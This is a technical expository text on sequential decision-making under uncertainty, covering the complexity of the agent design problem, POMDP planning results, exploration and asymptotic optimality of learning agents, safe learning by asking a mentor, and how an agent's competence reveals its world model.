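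Bonet considers tasks in which every action has a positive cost until the agent is certain that it has reached a goal. If some policy has a finite cost, an optimal policy exists, even without discounting. Since nothing is random, an agent that returns to an earlier belief will repeat the same steps forever. Only finitely many policies avoid such loops, so one of them has the lowest cost.

For the worst case, Bonet adds the highest possible cost of each step to the worst cost of what follows. This can overstate the true worst case when costs depend on a hidden state. Suppose an agent has to take two steps, which cost 2 then 1 if the key is on the left, and 1 then 2 if it is on the right. The total is 3 in both cases. If the agent perceives nothing between the steps, Bonet's formula gives 2 + 2 = 4, because it combines the cost of the first step when the key is on the left with the cost of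 the second when the key is on the right. Including the accumulated cost in the state would correct this but would increase the number of belief sets.

Ng and Jordan's conversion moves all of a POMDP's later randomness into the initial state, but it does not bring every POMDP into Bonet's class. The initial state then contains an infinite list of random numbers, and Bonet's results require finitely many states. If the cloudy pane's error were fixed at the start, a second look would repeat the first and the agent would learn nothing from it. If the error is independent each time, every look uses another number from the list, and the agent can keep learning without ever becoming certain.

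## How hard it is to find a successful agent

The computer scientists Wooldridge and Dunne turned the search for a successful agent into a yes-or-no question called the agent design problem. Given an environment and a task, is there an agent that succeeds on every possible run? The task is either to reach a goal state (an achievement task) or to avoid bad states (a maintenance task).

The environments are set-valued and may depend on the whole run. A table of the function τ would need an entry for every run, so the input instead contains a short program that quickly computes the states that can follow a given run and action. The number of actions in a run is also limited. Laurence and colleagues set this limit to the number of states times the number of available actions, which is 24 for six states and four actions. Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems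 in agent-based systems*, points out that the original definition of the limit did not make sense, and makes the limit a separate part of the input. The original proofs essentially still hold.

Complexity theory measures how the work of answering such a question grows with the length n of the input. It sorts problems into classes:

- P: a program can find the answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³.
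- NP: every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. In co-NP, every "no" has one.
- Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy: the answer is "yes" if some short candidate passes a polynomial-time test against every short challenge.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the calculation takes.
- EXPTIME and EXPSPACE: the time or memory is at most 2 to the power of a polynomial. 2-EXPTIME allows one more exponential.

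A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P, NP, Σ₂ᵖ and PSPACE are all different, but nobody has proved it. EXPTIME-complete problems, however, are provably outside P.

### The environment as an opponent

For agents that observe and remember every state, the design problem for both achievement and maintenance tasks is NP-complete in deterministic history-dependent environments and PSPACE-complete in nondeterministic ones. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is in P for both deterministic and nondeterministic environments.

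An environment from a proof by Laurence and colleagues helps explain the difference. It contains a logical formula whose variables x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, … can each be true or false. The agent sets x₁, the environment sets y₁, the agent sets x₂, and so on. At the end, the environment moves to the goal state if these values make the formula true. The environment is history-dependent because its last step depends on all the earlier choices.

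Without the y variables, the environment is deterministic and the agent only needs a list of values. Anyone can check a proposed list by running it, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because finding values that make a formula true is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

When the environment sets the y variables, the agent must succeed whatever the environment does, but it can see each y before choosing the next x. The question is whether there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂, and so on, the formula is true. This alternation between "there is" and "for every" makes the problem PSPACE-complete. If the formula is "x₂ equals y₁", the agent succeeds by copying y₁, but no fixed list of values works. A proof that an agent succeeds may therefore have to include its response to every sequence of moves by the environment. With 20 moves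 and two options for each, there are more than a million sequences. A program can still check them with little memory by going through them one at a time.

Stewart describes the interaction as a game and proves the result with alternating Turing machines. These are abstract computers with two kinds of branching. In the first kind, at least one continuation has to accept the input, and in the second, all of them do. The agent's choices correspond to the first kind and the environment's to the second. If the task requires only one possible run to reach the goal, the environment's choices also correspond to the first kind, and the problem is NP-complete even in a nondeterministic environment.

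In a state-dependent environment, the agent still faces an opponent, but two runs that end in the same state pose the same problem from then on. A program can therefore work backwards, as in backward induction with the worst-case rule:

1. Mark every goal state.
2. Mark every state in which some action has only marked states as possible outcomes.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

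If the initial state is marked, some agent succeeds. Marking takes at most as many rounds as there are states, and from a state marked in round k, the agent may need k actions.

### Three states and two actions

One might hope that the problem becomes easy in small environments, but Stewart proves that it is PSPACE-complete with only three states and two actions. The classification of smaller cases shows what each part contributes:

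- With two states and at least two actions, an achievement task is NP-complete. One state is the goal, so until the agent succeeds, the run just repeats the other state. The environment has no way of sending the agent down different paths, and a list of actions is enough.
- With at least three states and a single action, the problem is co-NP-complete. The agent has no choices to make, and one run that misses the goal proves that the answer is "no".
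- With two states and one action, neither side has a meaningful choice, and the problem is P-complete.
- With one state, the problem is trivial.

The same classification holds for maintenance tasks. It depends on Stewart's separate limit on how many times the agent can act. If that limit were the number of states times the number of available actions, an agent with three states and two available actions could act only six times, and a program could check every run.

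Three states are enough because the environment's program can read the whole run and use it as memory. To make such an environment state-dependent, a modeller might have to add a record of the run to each state. For 20 actions, that could mean 6²⁰ records, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The marking procedure runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but this number is now exponential in the length of the original input. Stewart concludes that limiting the number of states and actions will not make the problem tractable, and that the most obvious alternative is to restrict the rule for the next state. Requiring this rule to be computable in linear time is not restrictive enough, because all the results still hold.

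Designers usually want a maintenance task to last much longer than an achievement task. Stewart therefore also considers runs of up to 2ᵇ actions, where b is the limit given in the input. The problem is then EXPSPACE-complete if there are at least three states and two actions.

### Agents that use less information

Laurence and colleagues prove that the design problem for achievement tasks in nondeterministic history-dependent environments is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for reactive agents, which use only the current state, and for oblivious agents, which follow a fixed list of actions. It is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for agents that use only the last k states and the actions between them, for any fixed k.

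The formula environment again helps explain why. When the agent has to set x₂, the current state indicates only that it is time to set x₂, not what the environment did before. A reactive agent therefore always chooses the same value for x₂, so it fails if the formula is "x₂ equals y₁". The long alternation shrinks to a single change, and the question becomes whether there are values for all the x variables that make the formula true for all values of the y variables.

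The problem's complexity class measures how hard it is to decide whether a successful agent exists. The class is lower when agents can use less information, because there are fewer agents to consider and their descriptions are shorter. With six states and four actions, there are only 4⁶ = 4,096 reactive agents, and each can be described in 12 bits. An oblivious agent that acts 24 times takes 48 bits. An agent with perfect recall may need a separate instruction for each of exponentially many runs, so its description can be too long to serve as the candidate in a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

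Having less information does not help the agent itself. If a designer considers only reactive agents, it is easier to determine whether a successful one exists, but more often none does.

In deterministic history-dependent environments, all these problems are NP-complete. This is expected for oblivious agents, since any agent in a deterministic environment needs only a fixed list of actions.

POMDPs with a finite horizon show the same pattern. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete in general, but NP^PP-complete if the policy must have a short description. NP^PP is a class within PSPACE whose problems involve finding a short candidate, as in NP, but checking the candidate may require working out such things as whether more than half of all random runs succeed. Policies need this kind of check because an expected reward depends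 on all the runs, whereas one bad run is enough to refute a claim about the worst case.

### Tasks without a step limit

If there is no limit on the number of actions, a successful list of actions can be extremely long. Suppose a light appears on one of four rings, which have 2, 3, 5 and 7 positions. It starts at the first position of its ring and moves on by one each time the agent waits. The agent succeeds if it presses a button when the light is at the last position. If it presses at any other time, it can never succeed.

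An agent that sees the light has to wait at most six times. An oblivious agent doesn't know which ring the light is on, so it must wait until the light would be at the last position whichever ring it is on. This first happens after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 − 1 = 209 waits. Adding two rings with 11 and 13 positions increases the number of positions only from 17 to 41, but it increases the number of waits to 30,029. The example adapts a construction by Bonet in which acting too early has no effect, which would allow the agent to deal with one ring at a time. To prevent this, an early press is fatal here.

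Since the list can be this long, it no longer serves as a short proof. Laurence and colleagues state without proof that the combined task of reaching one kind of state while avoiding another is already PSPACE-hard for oblivious agents in state-dependent nondeterministic environments. If the agent can see the state, the marking procedure solves the same task in polynomial time, provided it never marks a bad state. Observation therefore makes this problem easier, assuming P and PSPACE are different.

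The problem for oblivious agents in history-dependent environments was Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but it had a single goal and a stated limit on the number of actions. The problem here is harder, even though the environment is state-dependent, because without a limit one also has to decide whether some number of actions is enough.

Laurence and colleagues also state that the problem for oblivious agents remains decidable for every Boolean combination of achievement and maintenance tasks if the environment is state-dependent. This is plausible because there are only finitely many belief sets.

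In history-dependent environments without a step limit, it is undecidable whether an agent can reach the goal, meaning that no program gives the right answer for every input. An environment can simulate an arbitrary computer program for as many steps as the run is long, and enter the goal state when the program halts. Deciding whether an agent can reach the goal would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This environment is deterministic and needs only one action, so the undecidability does not come from nondeterminism or a lack of observation.

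If some agent can succeed at an achievement task, a program that tries ever longer plans will eventually find one. But for a maintenance task, no finite search of this kind can confirm that an agent will avoid the bad states forever.

### Planning with hidden states

Planning researchers mostly study state-dependent environments, and their results depend on how the input describes the environment. An explicit description lists every state and transition. A compact description lists facts that can be true or false, such as whether mail is waiting, and specifies how actions change them. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion states, so a problem can be easy relative to the number of states but hard relative to the length of its compact description.

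In the table, "certain success" means reaching a goal with probability 1, with no limit on the number of steps. The other questions are whether some policy has an expected reward above a given threshold.

| Question | Description | State observed | State partly hidden | Nothing observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, finite horizon | Explicit | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
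| Expected reward, infinite horizon with discounting | Explicit | P-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Certain success | Explicit | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Certain success | Compact | EXPTIME-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

The results for MDPs and for POMDPs with a finite horizon come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). MDPs are P-complete, so highly parallel computers probably can't speed up the search for an optimal policy very much, but deterministic MDPs can be solved very fast in parallel.

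A construction that Bonet uses shows how hiding a state makes planning harder. The environment chooses one clause of a formula, such as "x₁ or x₂" from "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)". The agent then sets the variables one at a time, and succeeds if it makes the chosen clause true. If the agent sees the clause, it only needs to set one variable correctly. If it doesn't, it can guarantee success only by making every clause true at once, which is the satisfiability problem again.

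When the agent receives some percepts, its best action can depend on everything it has perceived and done. The problem then resembles the one in a history-dependent environment, except that chance, not an opponent, chooses the percepts. This is why finite-horizon POMDPs are in the same complexity class as Wooldridge and Dunne's nondeterministic environments.

### Undecidable thresholds and certain success

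Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) show in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that planning can be undecidable when the agent operates over an infinite or indefinite horizon and has only probabilistic information about the state. Their result covers discounted and undiscounted total rewards.

In the discounted case, an optimal policy exists, but no program can always determine whether its value exceeds a given threshold. A program can still calculate the optimal value as accurately as one likes, because late rewards count for little and it can ignore everything after some distant step. Increasingly accurate approximations eventually show whether the value exceeds the threshold, unless the two are exactly equal. Without discounting, ignoring late steps may not give an accurate approximation, because a policy might collect most of its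 reward very late.

Even when states are hidden, a planner can determine whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. It only has to know which states are possible, so it can search through the finitely many belief sets. It can't always determine whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.9.

The number of belief sets also explains the last two rows of the table. It is exponential in the number of states, so with an explicit description a search through all belief sets takes exponential time. Bonet credits the corresponding completeness result to Littman. With a compact description, n facts give 2ⁿ states, so the number of belief sets is doubly exponential in n. Five facts give 32 states and more than four billion belief sets.

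*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) proves that planning from compact descriptions is 2-EXPTIME-complete when states are partly hidden. It also gives new proofs that the problem is EXPTIME-hard with full observation, a case Littman had already classified, and EXPSPACE-hard with no observation. Planning is easier for an agent that observes nothing than for one that observes a little, because a plan without observations never branches. The planner only has to track one belief set at a time, which takes one bit of memory per state.

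Goals without an end point require a different formulation. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* (Rintanen, 2012) considers plans without probabilities, because expected rewards over an infinite horizon lead to undecidability. Some of these plans must keep a property true forever, as in a maintenance task, and others must reach a goal repeatedly.

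If only the initial state is unknown and nothing random happens afterwards, planning can be much easier. Bonet notes that a policy then has at most as many branches as there are possible initial states. In the twelve-coin puzzle, the policy can't have more than 24 branches, however many weighings it uses. If the branches are also short, the whole policy can serve as a short proof that a policy exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for explicit descriptions. Mastermind and the coin puzzle both belong to this class. The example with the rings has only one branch, but its length grows faster than any polynomial in the number of rings, so the plan is too long to serve as such a proof.

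## When the environment's law is unknown

Suppose the cabinet has glass fronts, but the agent doesn't know how keys fall. If it shakes the cabinet 100 times and sees the key land on the left 70 times, it can estimate the probability of "left" at 0.7, with a typical error of about 0.05. Each observed outcome is a sample from the environment's law, but the agent gets samples only for the actions it takes in the states it visits. Whether these are enough depends on how we judge the agent and whether it can recover from its mistakes.

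### Tea or coffee

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies an agent that starts without prior probabilities. In one example, Bob has just got married and makes either tea or coffee every evening before his wife comes home. How much she likes the drink depends on her mood, which Bob can't predict. He also doesn't know how much she would like either drink in any given mood.

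In general, there are finitely many actions and states, and a fixed table of positive payoffs u(a, s) that the agent doesn't know. In each round, nature chooses a state s, the agent chooses an action a without seeing s, and the agent receives u(a, s). Nature may know the table and take the whole history into account. Under perfect monitoring, the agent sees both the state and the payoff after acting. Under imperfect monitoring, it sees only the payoff.

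Under perfect monitoring, Bob observes the outcome, because he knows last night's mood before he chooses again. But under either kind of monitoring, he doesn't know tonight's mood when he makes the drink.

Monderer and Tennenholtz judge the agent by two criteria. The maxmin criterion applies the worst-case rule to a single round, which is good if the agent receives at least v, the highest payoff that one action can guarantee. The competitive-ratio criterion compares the payoff with M(s), the best payoff available in the same state:

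CR = min over a of [max over s of M(s)/u(a, s)]

A round is good if M(s)/u(a, s) is at most CR. An agent that knew the payoff table could make every round good, always getting at least 1/CR of what it would have got by seeing the state first. Without knowing the table, an agent should still eventually have good rounds nearly all the time, whatever the payoffs are and whatever nature does.

The maxmin criterion is easy to satisfy, even with imperfect monitoring. The agent tries every action once and from then on chooses the action whose lowest payoff so far is highest. At least one action is safe, meaning it never yields less than v. If another action yields less than v, its lowest payoff falls below that of the safe action, and the agent never chooses it again. So with n actions, at most n − 1 rounds can yield less than v. Bob has at most one such evening. This policy is deterministic and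 only requires the agent to tell which of two payoffs is larger.

### Why the payoff alone can be too little

Under the competitive-ratio criterion, no policy works in general with imperfect monitoring. An example adapted from one by Monderer and Tennenholtz shows why. Tea has the same payoff in two possible games, but coffee doesn't.

| Drink | Happy | Sad | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, in either game | 50 | 10 | 2 |
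| Coffee, in the first game | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Coffee, in the second game | 5 | 1 | 25 |

In the first game, tea is always better, so CR is 1 and only evenings with tea are good. In the second game, the worst ratio is 25/2 = 12.5 for tea and 10 for coffee, so CR is 10. Serving tea is then a mistake whenever Bob's wife is nervous.

Suppose the three moods are equally likely every evening, whatever happened before. In both games, tea yields 50, 10 or 2 with equal probability, and coffee yields 25, 5 or 1 with equal probability, so Bob can't tell from his payoffs which game he is playing. He has to serve tea almost every evening to do well in the first game, but doing so in the second game is a mistake on about a third of evenings. Knowing how the moods vary, or that he is playing one of these two games, wouldn't help him.

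Bob can maximize his average payoff without knowing which game he is playing. Tea averages about 20.7 and coffee about 10.3 in both games, so he can always serve tea. The competitive ratio is harder to optimize because it depends on what the other drink would have been worth on the same evening. With perfect monitoring, Bob can learn this because his wife's moods recur. If he serves coffee once when she turns out to be happy, he can tell from the payoff, 25 or 5, which game he is playing.

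Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a good policy always exists with perfect monitoring. For any δ between 0 and 1, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps a table of payoffs and fills in an entry when it first sees that action in that state.
2. It calculates the ratios from the payoffs it knows, using 1 for every entry that is still blank.
3. With probability 1 − δ/8, it picks an action whose worst ratio is lowest. Otherwise, it picks any action at random.

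The agent can be misled by an action in a given state only until it has tried a sufficiently better action in that state. With n actions, it tries the better one with probability at least δ/(8n) on each visit to the state. There are finitely many state-action pairs, so such mistakes eventually become rare. After some number of rounds K, the share of good rounds stays at 1 − δ or more, with probability at least 1 − δ. A single policy can achieve this for every δ by using smaller and smaller values of δ over longer and longer periods.

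They call the policy efficient because K is bounded by a polynomial in 1/δ and the number of actions or states, whichever is larger. But for three actions, three states and δ = 0.1, the K in their proof is about 159,000, which is more than 400 years of evenings. The policy may learn much faster in practice, but the maxmin policy always has at most two bad rounds with three actions.

Perfect monitoring is not enough if the agent's policy is deterministic. Suppose action 1 yields 1 in state 1, action 2 yields 2 in state 2, and nature can predict the agent's choices and always picks the state with the same number. The agent then never learns what action 2 yields in state 1 or what action 1 yields in state 2. Only action 2 gives good rounds if these payoffs are 30 and 10 respectively, and only action 1 does if they are 10 and 30. The agent behaves identically in both cases, so in one of them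 at least half its rounds are bad. A randomising agent avoids this because nature can't predict its choice and sometimes picks the other state.

The competitive ratio measures Bob's choice against his wife's mood that evening, whatever caused it. It doesn't include the damage an action does to later states, so if his coffee on Monday upsets her for the rest of the week, the later evenings can still be good rounds.

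### Heaven or hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a two-action problem to show how serious such damage can be. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It sees every state and learns the law from a single action, but by then it can no longer use the knowledge.

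If the reward per step is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, an agent that chooses the first action with probability p has an expected reward per step of p when the first action leads to heaven and 1 − p when the second does. No policy can guarantee an expected reward above 1/2 per step, whereas an agent that knew the law would get 1. An agent that observes every percept may therefore still be unable to learn to act optimally.

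One way around the problem is to assume that the agent can always recover. Another is to ignore past mistakes and ask only whether the agent eventually does as well as possible from where it is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, take the second approach. For a history h up to step t, they compare the best attainable value with the value of the agent's policy:

gap(t) = V*(h) − V^π(h)

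Values are discounted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value goes to 0 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n steps goes to 0 as n grows. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

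An agent that has entered hell satisfies both definitions, because every policy does equally badly there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it apparently unavoidable when agents learn in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

### How much to explore

Even this lenient standard can be impossible to meet. Lattimore and Hutter consider the class of all deterministic environments that a computer program can simulate. In these environments, the history determines the next percept, and the agent knows the history, so it lacks only the law. They prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for this class under any computable discounting.

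A simplified version of the proof uses a constant discount factor of 0.9 and an environment where going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down always gives 0. Each step down lowers the rescaled value at that moment by at least 0.05, so a strongly optimal deterministic agent must stop going down after some step T. A second environment is the same up to T, but the first step down after T yields 0 and every later one yields 1. Because the agent no longer goes down, it never discovers this and continues to get 1/2, while going down would have a value of 0.9.

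A weakly optimal agent can keep exploring, as long as it does so less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter construct such an agent for a constant discount factor. It goes through a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. With natural logarithms, it explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps.

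The bursts have to get longer because some environments reveal a better option only after a whole sequence of actions. With a constant discount factor, only a fixed number of future steps matters much, and the bursts eventually last longer than that. From then on, each burst has the same small chance of containing the right sequence, so the agent almost surely performs it at some point and rejects any model that was causing it to choose much worse actions than it could have.

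This balance can become impossible if the agent grows more far-sighted with age. Suppose the reward at step k has the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so that at step t, half the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. Going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 1/4, but going down from step t to step 2t may unlock a reward of 1 for every later step down. Starting at step 1,000, a successful attempt takes about a thousand steps and is worth roughly 0.625, compared with 0.5 for going up. An agent that keeps making such attempts loses too much in an environment where there is nothing to unlock, but one that stops fails in an environment where the reward becomes available later. No deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal under this discounting.

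No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal under any discounting, because an environment can run the same program and give a reward of 1 only when the agent takes a different action from the one the program outputs. Lattimore and Hutter's agent is not computable.

The result about strong optimality doesn't extend to randomising agents. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that an agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t, so that the probability goes to 0 but the agent still explores infinitely often. Their agent, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. It is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon does not keep growing.

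Inq needs this more complicated rule because exploring with probability 1/t can miss rare opportunities. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of something that is visible only at exponentially spaced steps. If these steps are 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent using the 1/t rule explores at only one of them on average, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

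*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a newer agent that explores at a fixed rate. It predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action, without modeling the environment, and usually chooses the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, one can set up the agent so that its gap eventually stays at or below ε. The main condition is that the agent's hypotheses include the correct distribution of its own future rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on the agent's future actions, which depend on its predictions.

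### What curiosity leads to

An agent that keeps exploring everything will eventually either be destroyed or become so restricted that it can't destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues prove this for strongly asymptotically optimal agents, assuming that the agent's value does not approach the maximum. Under that assumption, any given event, including the agent's destruction, almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than a negligible probability.

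Their proof resembles the argument about going up and down. If the agent stopped trying some course of action, some computable environment would fit everything it has seen but give maximal reward forever after one more attempt. The agent must therefore keep trying every computable course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.00004.

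Kim and Lee's agent faces the same danger. Because it explores at a fixed rate, it will eventually perform any short sequence of actions that remains available.

A Bayesian agent can be more cautious. It has a prior probability for each possible environment and maximises its expected value under the mixture of them. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever or starts to give 1 at some unknown step. The prior probability that it gives 0 forever is 1/2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it gives 0 forever rises to 102/103. The expected value of another attempt is then at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to give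 1 at step 200, the agent gets only half the attainable reward from then on.

The agent has seen every percept and made no mistake in its calculations. It stopped exploring because it judged that exploring further was not worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable given the dangers. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, whose hypotheses include all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a poor choice of prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and that adding exploration can help.

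### When a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally

Hutter gives a condition under which a Bayesian agent does succeed. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the optimal average in every environment in the class. Hutter proves that if any policy is self-optimising for a finite or countable class, then the Bayesian policy is too, provided its prior gives every environment in the class a positive probability. Either policy may depend on a horizon fixed in advance.

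The proof compares the Bayesian policy with some other policy that does well in every environment. Let w be the prior probability of the true environment, and let Δ be the other policy's shortfall from the optimum, averaged over the prior. The Bayesian policy has the highest value under the mixture, so its average shortfall is at most Δ. In this average, its shortfall in the true environment has weight w. No shortfall is negative, so its shortfall in the true environment is at most Δ/w. If the other policy comes within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment and w is 0.1, the Bayesian policy comes within 0.01 of the optimum in the true environment.

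The theorem doesn't help with heaven and hell, because no policy is self-optimising there. It does apply to ergodic MDPs, which Hutter defines as those where some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent that will act for m steps in such an MDP can act at random for about m^(2/3) of them, count the transitions it sees, and then follow the policy that is best according to its estimates. If m is a million, it explores for about 10,000 steps, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by something on the order of 0.01. The agent must be able to see the states to count the transitions between them.

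For discounted rewards, Hutter's result on ergodic MDPs requires the agent's horizon to keep growing, as it does with weights of 1/k². A constant discount factor keeps the horizon fixed, so the time spent learning is never negligible. In Lattimore and Hutter's class, however, a growing horizon makes even weak optimality impossible, because in the up-and-down environments the agent may need to run an experiment as long as its horizon. In an ergodic MDP, it can learn enough in a period that is short compared with its horizon.

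Hutter's discounted version of self-optimisation is also stricter than strong asymptotic optimality, because the agent must be able to take over after any sequence of earlier actions, not just its own. Kim and Lee prove that their agent doesn't necessarily meet this standard. Restricting the class of environments can also help. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality for agents that act on favourable hypotheses, if the class of environments is finite or compact.

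Even when no policy is self-optimising, the Bayesian policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weak because, in the heaven and hell problem, always choosing the first action and always choosing the second are both Pareto-optimal.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can ask for help can avoid testing dangerous actions itself. Cohen and colleagues propose a Bayesian agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to 0. The mentor has to be safe but does not need to be an expert.

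Mentee's guarantee again concerns its performance from its current position. Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result, which compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the agent enters hell and the mentor wouldn't have, the loss counts in full. Under standard assumptions about online learning, both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question go to 0.

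The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor when the current state is unlike those it has learned about. In the problem of heaven and hell, it can ask before its first action and copy the answer. The method requires that the agent see the state, because otherwise it couldn't tell when a situation is unfamiliar, and that what it learns in one state carry over to similar ones.

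Earlier regret guarantees of this kind, including one by Kosoy, assumed a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, but learning can be very slow if states vary along many dimensions. With n dimensions, their bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step after a million steps would be about 0.03 with one dimension and 0.5 with ten.

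## What an agent's competence reveals about its model of the environment

An agent that acts well in an environment seems to know something about how that environment works, and an observer may be able to recover this knowledge from the agent's choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can do this if the agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. The observer sets the goals and infers the environment, unlike in inverse reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that the agent observes every outcome, but Cifuentes later proved a similar result for agents that may observe nothing.

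### Goals that force a choice

Richens and colleagues consider an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is deterministic. For every goal up to a certain length, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve, where δ is the agent's regret parameter.

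Suppose an agent can shake the glass-fronted cabinet as often as it likes, gently or hard. An observer wants to know p, the probability that a gentle shake moves the key from the right drawer to the left. Call every gentle shake with the key on the right an attempt, and a success if the key moves left. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- Start with a gentle shake, then have at most k successes in n attempts.
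- Start with a hard shake, then have more than k successes in n attempts.

After the first shake, the agent has to keep making attempts but can't influence how they turn out, so the first shake is a bet on the number of successes, which has a binomial distribution. If p is 0.5 and n is 100, there are more than 40 successes with probability 0.97, so a good agent starts with a hard shake when k is 40. When k is 60, it starts with a gentle shake, because there are at most 60 successes with probability 0.98.

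The observer asks about every k from 0 to n and notes where the agent switches from hard to gentle. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which differs from pn by at most 1, so the observer can estimate p by dividing the switching point by n. The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, but the switching point stays within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of pn. The estimate p̂ therefore satisfies

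|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

Richens and colleagues state the bound in terms of a goal's depth, the number of subgoals it contains. A goal with n attempts has depth 2n + 1, because the first action adds one subgoal and each attempt adds two. For any fixed δ below 1, the error goes to 0 as n grows, so even an agent that often fails reveals accurate probabilities if the same δ holds for long enough goals.

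The goals do have to be long. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is more likely to work, and that ranking is compatible with any value of either action's probability of success.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan. If the agent is mistaken about the environment but acts almost optimally by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. An agent that believed p to be 0.8 would switch near k = 80, whatever the true value of p.

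### Agents that randomise

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that may choose their first action at random. The observer now looks for the largest k at which the agent is at least as likely to start hard as to start gently. For goals of depth 2n + 1 and δ below 1/2, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For a fixed δ, this still shrinks as 1/√n. This method requires the limit of 1/2 because an agent that always chooses between the two options by tossing a fair coin achieves every such goal with at least half the best possible probability, and its choices contain no information about p.

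The table compares the two kinds of agent for p = 0.5 and δ = 0.2. The second column gives the general bound, and the third gives the largest error possible for these values.

| Agent | Bound, n = 100 | Largest possible error, n = 100 | Bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.056 | 0.01 | 0.0056 |
| Randomising | 0.087 | 0.03 | 0.0072 |

The bounds are loose because they use general inequalities about distributions. With these values, a deterministic agent has to start hard for every k up to 48 and gently from 51 on, so the estimate lies between 0.49 and 0.51. A randomising agent can also toss a coin, which succeeds with probability 0.5. That is at least 0.8 times the better option's probability whenever the latter is 0.625 or less, as it is for every k from 48 to 51, so the estimate can be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.51.

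### Simpler goals and a faster rate

The goals used so far are unwieldy because a goal with 100 attempts has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) alternatives if we write out every permitted order of successes and failures. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes replaces these goals with ones that have only two alternatives: start with one action and then succeed at r attempts in a row, or start with another and then fail at s attempts in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an optimal agent's choice shows whether pʳ is larger than (1 − p)ˢ. When p is 0.2 and s is 100, the agent chooses the run of successes if r is at most 13 and the run of failures if r is 14 or more. The observer can conclude from this switch that p lies between about 0.193 and 0.201.

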